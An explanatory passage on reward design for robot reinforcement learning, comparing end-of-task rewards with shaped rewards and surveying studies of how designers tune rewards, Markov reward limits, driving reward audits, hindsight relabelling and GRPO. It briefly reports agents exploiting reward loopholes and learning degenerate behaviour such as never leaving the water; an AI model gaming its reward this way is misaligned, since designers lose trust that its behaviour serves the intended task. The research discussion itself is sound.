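Real chores are usually easier to learn because many sequences work. If each of the six steps places a different object and any order will do, 720 of the million sequences succeed, and about 1,400 tries are enough. Demonstrations help even more. A robot that has learned from people to make the right choice 90% of the time at each step completes all sixteen steps in about one run out of five. It can then learn from those successes, so it needs far fewer tries to learn from an end reward than a robot that starts from nothing.

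Zhai and colleagues prove a theorem about the benefit of rewards along the way. They measure it by counting sweeps of value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state from the values of its neighbours. With only an end reward, information about the goal travels back one step per sweep, so the number of sweeps needed equals the distance from the start to the goal. If the robot also earns a reward at subgoals that it must pass in a fixed order, the number falls to the longest distance between one subgoal and the next. In their small grid example, it drops from 8 to 3. For a table that takes 60 steps, with at most 6 steps between placed objects, it would drop from 60 to 6.

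Table setting fails some of the theorem's conditions. The outcome of each action must be certain, and the robot must be unable to reach the same subgoal twice in one attempt. But a robot can lift a plate off the table and place it again, so the designer would need a record of which objects the robot has already been rewarded for placing. Zhai and colleagues show what can go wrong when a robot can reach a subgoal repeatedly. In their example, the goal gives a reward of 10, the subgoal gives 100 each time, and γ is 0.9. Staying at the subgoal is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the robot never goes on to the goal.

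Objects can also go on the table in any order, so the task has several routes. For such tasks, the theorem requires that the end reward is not too large compared with the subgoal rewards. Even then, the robot may not find the shortest route, because it goes for whichever object it can place soonest, even if another order would finish the whole table earlier. A sweep is also a calculation on a known model of the task, so the saving does not translate directly into fewer attempts by a real robot.

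Some sparse rewards are also harder to learn from than others. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) builds on a 1993 result by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons, who considered a learner whose value estimates all start at zero, in a world where actions have no random effects. If the learner earns 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, its estimates stay at zero until it happens to reach the goal, which can take a time exponential in the number of states. If it instead loses 1 on every step, the estimate for each action it tries falls below those for untried actions, so it tries new ones. The time to reach the goal then grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

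That is a large improvement, but the limit is still high for a chore. With ten actions and the 65,536 combinations of objects in or out of place, it is about 43 billion steps, ignoring constant factors.

Sowerby and colleagues tested more detailed rewards on a line of 60 states with the goal at one end. Learning was slower when every subgoal gave the same reward than with a step penalty and a reward at the goal, while subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal made it faster. Well-chosen rewards on every state helped most, but others that barely separated good actions from bad ones did much worse.

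Their method for finding good rewards requires the designer to know the desired action in every state and the effect of every action. They also drew about 10 million reward functions at random for a small grid world with a goal and a lava pit, and only about 5,000 (0.05%) made the desired policy optimal. A designer would guess better than chance, but the result suggests that many dense rewards lead to the wrong policy.

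### Why the hurried run wins

An end reward is given only for the result, but discounting makes it favour speed, which is why the hurried run scored 0.57 and the careful one 0.55. Zhai and colleagues prove this more generally for tasks in which each action has a certain outcome. If γ is below 1 and the only reward is at the goal, the learner ends up taking the shortest path, even if that path is only one step shorter.

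A discount factor closer to 1 makes the preference weaker. With γ = 0.999 the two returns are 0.946 and 0.943, so the gap is about a sixth as large, and a learner with noisy estimates may never detect it. Long tasks need a value this close to 1 anyway. For the robot that folds a T-shirt in 10,000 commands, a γ of 0.99 per command would shrink the reward to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

With γ = 1 and no penalty per step, the careful run, the hurried run, and a run that waves a knife around and finishes at step 99 all earn the same return. The trained policy then depends on the robot's initial policy and on chance. If the robot first learned from people who dragged the plates, the reward does not discourage dragging.

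An end reward does favour care when carelessness can make the task fail. Suppose dragging the plates sometimes breaks one, so the hurried run sometimes fails. With γ = 0.99, finishing three steps sooner raises the return by about 3%, so a careful run that always succeeds has the higher expected return if the hurried run fails more than about 3% of the time. The reward can therefore teach a robot to grip glasses firmly, because a broken glass spoils the result, but not to protect the tabletop or keep quiet.

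Designers sometimes choose a value for the discount factor γ because it makes training work better, but the choice also sets how much of its chance of success the robot will give up to finish sooner. At γ = 0.99, a robot will accept an almost 1% lower chance of success to save one step.

### Preferences that depend on earlier steps

Some preferences about how a task is done cannot be written as a Markov reward, the kind used in most of reinforcement learning, even with perfect sensors. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

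Suppose a robot carries two stacks of plates from the kitchen in two trips, and can walk round the table on the left or the right each time. The household does not mind which side it uses, as long as it is the same both times so that people can keep out of its way. The state records where the robot and the plates are, but not which way the robot went on the first trip. Let the reward for the first trip be *a* on the left and *b* on the right, and the reward for the second be *c* on the left and *d* on the right. Both routes are equally long, so we can include any discount in *c* and *d*.

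| First trip | Second trip | The household's view | Return | Return if a = c = 1 and b = d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Good | a + c | 2 |
| Right | Right | Good | b + d | 0 |
| Left | Right | Bad | a + d | 1 |
| Right | Left | Bad | b + c | 1 |

The two good returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two bad ones, so the good runs cannot both score higher than the bad ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. The designer could reward the left side, as in the last column, but that reward is wrong whenever the robot has to start on the right. For example, if a chair blocks the left side during the first trip and someone then moves it, the robot will go right and then left.

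In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can capture some tasks, whether a task is described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal if and only if the designer can list the permitted actions for each state separately, and every policy that keeps to the lists is acceptable. The robot's task fails this test because the lists would have to permit every direction in each state, which would also let the robot change direction.

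These cases are not rare in small worlds. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in worlds that mostly had four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. If the designer wants one particular policy, a matching reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can give +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other, though this requires knowing the right action in every state.

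Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on a textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slips sideways in 35% of its moves. They wanted two very cautious policies that never step towards the fire. The algorithm found a reward that taught these policies quickly, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. The algorithm needs a complete description of the world. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may not be able to use one reward for every home.

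A larger state solves the problem of the two trips. If the robot stores one extra bit for the side it used first, the designer can give a reward of 1 for using the same side again. BDDL does something similar when it stores the highest temperature a chicken leg has reached. Reward machines are a general way to do this. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into a Markov one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), a robot in an office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for finishing three subtasks, but only in the right order. However, the designer must know in advance which facts to store, and each extra bit can double the number of states.

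Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences must satisfy five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- The household can compare any two outcomes, or call them equal.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- A preference does not flip when both options carry the same chance of some third outcome.
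- For any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one.

Under the fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step before two possible continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The step can therefore weaken the preference but not reverse it. The two trips break this condition because going left first makes the household prefer left, and going right first makes it prefer right.

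Most of the intermediate preferences for table setting do not have this problem. A knife points at a guest or a plate lands hard at a particular moment, so a Markov reward can penalize each as it happens. The hard part is measuring these events and choosing the numbers. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to set a penalty for "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". The limits on Markov rewards therefore do little to explain why designers reward only the end, and an end-state check is itself a Markov reward with the same limits.

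The first of the five conditions may matter more in practice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a single number cannot represent goals that a person considers impossible to compare. A household may have no view on how much noise a gentler landing is worth, which is different from finding the two equally good. Any reward that includes both noise and gentleness must set an exchange rate between them, so the designer decides for the household. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the conditions of Bowling and colleagues as one possible way to connect rewards to preferences, and leave the alternatives to future work.

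## What reward designers say and do

The shaping theorem lets designers keep the success signal as the reward and guide learning with a potential function. The evidence on whether they do this, and why some reward only the finished task, comes from the reasons they give in their papers and from a few studies in which researchers questioned them or watched them work.

### Reasons in print

Papers on robots trained on success alone usually explain the choice in a sentence or two, often citing convenience. Mu and colleagues call a completion signal "significantly easier to obtain" than a dense reward. They add that it often comes directly from the environment, since whoever sets up a task has to define success anyway. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) attributes the wide use of sparse rewards on real robots to "simplicity and stability". Its example is a system that trains a small image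 classifier to recognise success and uses its output as the reward.

Another reason to reward only the finished task is that the reward then matches how the designer will judge the robot. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* uses closely matching rewards and evaluations in eight tasks for a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. In the bottle task, the robot earns 10 when the bottle reaches a height of 25 cm, and the evaluation uses the same height. In the pouring task, a ping-pong ball must end up in a cup, within 5 cm of the cup's centre, in both training and testing. The designers say these rewards saved labour because they did not have to tune a dense reward for each task.

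Every task carries two small motion penalties, but only the dish-rack task, one of eight, has other changes to its reward. In that task, the robot also earns 2 for moving back towards its starting pose once the plate is in the rack, although the success test covers only the plate. The reward for success is 50 instead of 10. The rewards can stay this simple partly because the robot starts from 90 to 170 human demonstrations per task, and training keeps it close to the actions it learned from them.

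A designer may also want to let the policy find its own method. In *AlphaNIST* (2026), a single policy trained with a binary reward and no demonstrations learned to assemble many kinds of parts. It discovered that repeatedly tapping one side of a nut would advance it along the thread. A designer writing a dense reward for the same task might well have rewarded steady turning and ruled out tapping.

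Researchers give different accounts of how common sparse rewards are. Booth and colleagues wrote in 2023 that designers rarely use them in practice. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites ten robotics papers that rely on sparse outcome rewards alone and describes such work as common. Both statements can be true, because Booth and colleagues had all of reinforcement learning in mind, and many robots now start from demonstrations, which makes a first success much easier to reach. If so, sparse rewards were always convenient, but designers have only recently been able to rely on them.

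The reasons given in these papers are weak evidence of why designers chose sparse rewards. Authors write them after making the choice, and none of the papers describes a designer who tried to specify how the robot should behave and gave up. The reasons better support the claim that results are easy to check than the claim that it is hard to specify how a robot should do the task.

### Trial and error

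Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one. They wrote a reward, trained an agent on it, looked at the result and changed the reward. Fifteen had shaped their reward and six had not, but the researchers did not ask those six why. Seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

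Each round of trial and error can take days. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) concerns simulated people with realistic muscles, which researchers use to study how a person would operate a device. Testing one reward function for such a simulation takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation, so four rounds would take two to twelve days. The paper also reports that novices have no general guidelines and little information on which reward terms work best. A designer who already has a success test can skip most of these rounds, but learning is slower in the one that remains.

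### A small world with a known answer

Booth and colleagues also measured how trial and error affects the reward itself. They used Hungry Thirsty, a simulated square grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An attempt lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for a single step. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step.

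The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. It translates directly into a sparse reward of 1 for each such step and 0 for the rest. The agent can earn this reward many times, so it is not an end-state check, but an untrained agent receives almost only zeros.

A reward function in this world has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. In the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, the sparse metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might instead try [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], which penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent is not thirsty.

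Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers and threw out the combinations that obviously reward staying at the water, leaving 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each and ranked the functions by the number of training steps on which the agents were not hungry. Then they changed the discount factor γ or the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the functions again.

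Booth and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a designer who found a good reward at γ = 0.99 had learned almost nothing about whether it would be good at γ = 0.8. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but performs poorly on new data.

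They repeated the test with four learning algorithms and 107 handwritten reward functions. With one of these functions, an agent using one algorithm spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, or about 46 per attempt. An agent using another algorithm with the same function spent a total of 107 steps without hunger over the same number of attempts. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 functions was the sparse metric.

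The ranking counts every step of training, so a reward that teaches the right behaviour slowly ranks low. The grid is also small enough for an agent to find the food by chance, whereas a robot in a kitchen can't be relied on to finish its task that way. The result still weakens the usual case for dense rewards, because the faster learning a designer gains by tuning one may disappear when the algorithm changes.

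### Judging moments instead of totals

The 107 functions came from a study in which Booth and colleagues watched 30 people who had all researched, used or studied reinforcement learning, including 17 PhD students and 7 undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. The food and water moved between training sessions, so the reward had to work for any placement.

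Booth and colleagues tested each reward by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the sparse metric did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people (53%) had written a reward that does not encode the task.

Overfitting was common too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier dropped a reward that did much better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. That is a broad definition of overfitting, and when the researchers averaged over all three algorithms instead, the figure was 11 out of 24 (46%).

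All but one of the 30 shaped their reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse metric.

Most of the invalid rewards came from the same mistake. Twenty-five people set their numbers by judging how good each situation was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that quenching thirst matters more than relieving hunger, and so submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The ranking is sensible, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all steps, and it collects 0.3 for every step it spends hungry but not thirsty.

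Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent walks from the water to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, which takes about ten steps on average, and walks back thirsty and hungry. The whole trip takes about 28 steps.

| Reward | One trip to the food | 28 steps of drinking |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 |
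| The sparse metric, [0, 0, 1, 1] | 10 | 0 |

The best policy under the expert's reward never leaves the water. The calculation even overstates the value of going for food, because the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty. The bonus for lifting plates has the same fault.

Only about 30% of participants remarked on how rewards accumulate. One of them explained during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Yet this person's reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

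The study is better evidence of how hard dense rewards are to write than of why people write them. The participants were mostly students with an hour for one toy task. They could win a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best by total score over training, which gave them a reason to shape the reward for faster learning. Nobody had to express a preference about how the agent did the task, since the whole goal was to keep it fed. Someone designing a reward for setting a table has to weigh many more quantities than these four numbers, and has no exact metric to test the result against.

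Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two versions of the reward, one to specify the problem and measure success, and another to help the algorithm learn. The designer may tune the second version freely. Projects that keep a success signal and add a potential already work this way.

### Rewards for driving

In driving, how the car drives matters to everyone as well as whether it arrives, so reward functions for driving show what happens when designers try to reward the manner of doing a task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail. All eight author teams who described how they designed their reward had used trial and error. They added up several weighted terms, then changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with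 how the car drove.

Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the problem the car was learning to solve, meaning the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an attempt and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors for the details missing from the other nine.

They judged that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour the designers assumed was good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes, as well as results. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One team acknowledged that its cars took poor lines through bends partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

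Knox and colleagues then compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher total. This mistake is easy to make. If a reward function gives 1 per kilometre and subtracts 10 for a crash, a car that crashes at the midpoint of a 30-kilometre trip gets 15 − 10 = 5, while the parked car gets 0.

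Raising the penalty to 25 fixes the order, since the crash now earns −10, but the reward still allows far too much risk. A successful trip earns 30, so a car that arrives on a quarter of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as staying parked. The reward favours driving whenever the car arrives more often than that. Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even point for the nine published functions. By their rough estimate, even the strictest would favour driving in a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, to which real-world standards do not apply.

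A designer might defend a mild penalty by saying that a severe one teaches an unskilled car not to move at all, like the table-setting robot that stands still. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

Their audit supports the claim that how a task is done is hard to weigh, since most of these specialists published rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car. The evidence is old, though, and it concerns research prototypes. The audit also does not favour an end-state check. Knox and colleagues repeat Sutton and Barto's advice to reward outcomes, but they count passenger comfort, fuel use and vehicle wear as outcomes, and these all build up along the way. One of their eight checks for a bad reward is whether it omits something that people care about. An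 end-state check for a set table contains no unsafe shaping, but it omits scratches, so it would fail that test in any household that cares about them.

### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

Comparing the crash with the parked car needs no formula for good driving, only a person's judgment that one drive is better than another. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some attempts, or says which is better in each of several pairs. The designer computes the return of each attempt under the proposed reward and compares the two orders, using a form of Kendall's tau:

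σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person's ranking and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only in the person's ranking. In one example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, which is higher than the parked car's, but a cautious person would rank it below the parked car. The four options make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

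The table-setting runs from earlier can be scored the same way. Say the household ranks the careful run first, the hurried run with the scratch second, and the run that ends with a glass missing last.

| Reward | Agree | Disagree | Tied by the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at success, no discount | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| +1 at success, γ = 0.99 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −1 per step, −10 for a scratch | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

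The undiscounted end reward ranks the runs with and without the scratch equally, while the discounted one ranks the run with the scratch higher, so the two rewards get different scores. But the score covers only the attempts that the person has seen. If none of them includes a knife swung past a guest, a reward can score 1 and still permit it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing different kinds of attempts, and they found in Hungry Thirsty that 12 such attempts gave nearly the same scores as 1,200.

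The designer can compute the score without training an agent or knowing the true reward. Potential-based shaping, a safe form of guidance, does not change the score when all the attempts start from the same situations.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw two reward functions at a time and picked the one that better fitted a ranking of 12 attempts. The ranking was supposedly from an expert but came from the task metric. Given only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the score and 95% with the score and a plot of the two rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding, at about 1.9 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.2. One participant found it "very hard to just look at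 the reward function and guess" the result.

Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of eight reward terms in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. The weights had to match the preferences of an expert, one of the researchers, who had picked the better landing in pairs of video clips. All the participants could see the clips' returns under their current weights, and six also saw the alignment score.

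Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when participants had the score and 20% when they did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Participants with the score reported a workload about 30% lower.

Even so, they adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand still took too much work, and trained a reward model directly on a person's choices between attempts instead. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, models trained this way captured distinct driving styles without anyone having to write a formula for them.

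The researchers judged the Lunar Lander rewards by one simple test, whether the craft touched down with at least one leg on the pad, but the practitioners needed dozens of adjustments to find eight weights that would pass it. Both studies of the score are small, and each began with a ranking or set of choices supplied by someone else, so neither measures how hard it is for a household to agree on those preferences. Bradley Knox or Peter Stone co-wrote both of these studies, as well as the driving audit and the Hungry Thirsty study. None of the four asked a designer who had chosen a sparse reward what the alternative would have required.

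## Experiments comparing rewards for the result with rewards for the steps

An end reward spares the designer most of the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed, but it usually slows learning. Several research groups have measured this slowdown by training the same system on the same task with different rewards. The end reward produced the better policy in some experiments, but in others the system learned nothing from it. The outcome depends mostly on how often the system already succeeds when training begins.

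### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for a robot to learn from attempts that fail under an end reward. Suppose a robot tries to push a box to one spot on a table and the box stops at another. The same movements would have succeeded if the second spot had been the goal. The training program therefore stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the spot where the box stopped as the goal, so the second copy ends in a success. This relabelling is sound because the goal affects only which actions the robot picks, not how the box responds to them. The policy takes the goal as an input, so practice at reaching one spot helps with others.

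Hindsight Experience Replay first tested relabelling on a row of switches. The learner flips one switch per step and receives −1 until the row matches a target pattern. Without relabelling, it solved rows of up to 13 switches (8,192 settings). With relabelling, it solved rows of 50 (about 10¹⁵ settings). The table for four, with 16 yes-or-no conditions, has as many combinations as a row of 16 switches, which is already too many for the learner without relabelling. The table is also harder because placing a glass takes many actions, while flipping a switch takes one.

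The next experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. With a binary reward, the standard algorithm learned none of the tasks, but adding relabelling let it solve all three almost perfectly. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after further training with random errors added to the positions it received.

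An arm that never grips the box always leaves it on the table. Every relabelled goal is then on the table too, so the arm learns nothing about lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore began half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with dense rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. Some of these rewards were the negative of the distance at each step, and others were the reduction in distance since the previous step. The arm solved none of the tasks with any of them, with or without relabelling. The researchers suggest that this happened partly because the rewards do not match the success test, which depends only on whether the object ends up close enough to the target. They also suggest that the rewards discourage exploration by penalising pushes in the wrong direction, which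 an untrained arm makes often. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

The dense rewards in this test were simple, and they replaced the success signal instead of adding a potential-based term to it. The result is therefore not evidence against the shaping that Ng and colleagues proved safe. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that every task has some reward that makes it easy to learn, but they think finding one may not be much easier than programming the movement by hand. They cite an earlier project that needed a reward with five weighted terms to teach an arm to stack one brick on another.

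### Stacking blocks with demonstrations

Andrychowicz also worked on the follow-up, *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, in which a simulated arm learned to stack blocks with the help of 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. During training, an extra term pulls the policy towards the demonstrator's action, but only where that action has a higher estimated value than the robot's own choice. The robot can therefore copy the demonstrators at first and depart from them once it finds something better. In a variant of the method, some training attempts start partway through a demonstration, with part of the tower already built.

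The table shows success rates. The agent receives the end reward only when every block is in place, and the block reward for each block in place.

| Task and reward | Demonstrations and relabelling | Same, with some starts partway through | Imitation alone | Relabelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, end reward | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks, end reward | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks, end reward | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
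| 4 blocks, block reward | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, block reward | 49% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6 blocks, block reward | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

The bottom block starts in place, so stacking two blocks takes one move and stacking four takes three. With demonstrations, the end reward was enough for one or two moves, but with three moves the success rate was only 1%. Rewarding each block placed raised it to 91%. The results come from very few training runs (five for three blocks, two for four or five, and one for six), so small gaps between columns mean little, but the gap between 1% and 91% is hard to attribute to chance.

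Adding a block to a tower risks knocking down the blocks already in place, which would lower the block reward. When the researchers removed the term that pulls the policy towards the demonstrations, the robot learned to place one more block and then stop.

Demonstrations also failed to help when training stopped using them. In one comparison, the robot first imitated the demonstrators and then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with relabelling. Its final success rates were 65% for two blocks and 1% for three, the same as with imitation alone. The policy started out well, but the value estimates guiding its updates were still untrained, so bad updates destroyed the imitated skill almost at once.

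### Household chores in BEHAVIOR

BEHAVIOR's chores are much longer than stacking a few blocks. Srivastava and colleagues trained a robot on the 12 simplest of the 100 chores, using the partial-credit score Q as the reward. When the robot controlled its own joints and saw only through its cameras, Q was 0 on all 12. It never met any of the conditions, so partial credit gave it no more information than a check for the finished chore would have.

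They then made the chores easier, one change at a time. In one test they started the robot from the state of the house shortly before the end of a successful human demonstration. Even with one second left, or about 30 actions, most of the robots failed. With ten seconds left, all of them did. In another test the robot chose among ready-made actions such as "grasp" and "open", and it earned partial credit on only one chore, bringing in wood, with a Q of 0.13. The robots made substantial progress only when the ready-made actions always worked because their physics wasn't simulated. With complete information about the state of the house as well, they consistently finished two chores.

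Li and colleagues trained robots on three chores, rewarding only success. Robots that controlled their joints directly failed every time on all three, but robots that used ready-made actions did fairly well.

| Chore | Direct joint control | Ready-made actions | Ready-made actions with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing decorations in a drawer | 0% | 48% | 55% |
| Collecting rubbish | 0% | 42% | 63% |
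| Wiping a table with a wet cloth | 0% | 77% | 88% |

Wiping the table takes 6 ready-made actions if the robot makes no mistakes, and collecting rubbish takes at least 16. The tasks in the earlier calculation of a blind search had the same lengths, but the real gap between the two tasks is far smaller than calculated.

Each ready-made action leaves out most of the difficulty. In training, an object sticks to the gripper once all the fingers touch it. When Li and colleagues tested the same policies with realistic grasping, success fell to 0% on every chore. A policy trained in simulation also failed all 26 times it tried to collect rubbish with a real robot.

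Neither team tested both an end reward and partial credit on the same chores, so their results cannot show which reward is better. They do suggest that the reward mattered less than the robot's skills, since partial credit did not help a robot that could not pick things up, and a reward for success alone was enough for a robot that had reliable actions to choose from.

### A penalty for every step

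Vasan and colleagues tested the reward of −1 per step on a much simpler task, in which a simulated two-joint arm moves its fingertip to a target. They compared it with a dense reward based on the distance to the target and with a reward of 1 for every step spent inside the target. They trained 30 policies with each reward.

The arm learned fastest with the dense reward, and more slowly and erratically with −1 per step. But the final policies trained with −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast as those trained with the dense reward when the target was large and twice as fast when it was small, and they stayed on it longer. They also earned as much dense reward as the policies trained on it when the target was large, and more when it was small.

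Part of this advantage may come from the way attempts ended, which made the training tasks slightly different. With the reward of −1 per step, an attempt ended only when the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped moving. With the other two rewards, attempts had a fixed length whether or not the fingertip did this, and many of the resulting policies had trouble coming to rest.

Vasan and colleagues also tried to predict, before training, whether a robot would learn from a reward of −1 per step. They let an untrained policy act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. Robots tended to learn better when this count was higher, and about ten hits seemed to be enough. The count depends partly on the time limit for each attempt. A real arm reached its target about 13 times with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds but only 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds, perhaps because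 a longer limit leaves it stuck for longer in unpromising positions. A designer can adjust the limit to get a high enough count without changing the task.

The method worked on four real robots, two arms and two small wheeled machines, which learned from camera images without demonstrations. Vasan and colleagues report a training time of two to three hours. Excluding resets and battery charging, the robots' experience ranged from 1.1 hours for the two arms to 4.4 hours for one of the wheeled robots. All the tasks were ones a robot can complete by accident, such as moving until a bean bag fills 12% of the camera's view. The threshold of ten hits does not apply to long chores, because 20,000 commands would cover only two attempts at folding a T-shirt.

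Standard algorithms learn almost nothing from a reward given only at the end when accidental success is very rare. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), two standard algorithms scored 0% on a simulated task called Unlock, and a third scored 0.02%. The paper's method scored 87.67%. The method describes the task as a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that must hold at certain times, and trains on a number that measures how nearly an attempt satisfies the formula. The designer still defines only success, but the learner gets graded feedback from that definition.

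### Comparing attempts in groups

Counting accidental successes also helps to explain results from language and video models. Researchers often train these with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. The score that decides whether training makes an attempt more or less likely is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

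If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. With a success rate of p and a group of k independent attempts, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.01 and k = 8, this is 1 − 0.01⁸ − 0.99⁸, or about 8%.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
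|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Larger groups are more often informative, but they do not reduce the number of attempts needed to get an informative group. At a success rate of 1%, the model needs about 104 attempts per informative group with groups of 8, and 135 with groups of 64. This calculation does not apply to learners that keep old attempts in memory, as in hindsight experience replay, because they can reuse a rare success many times.

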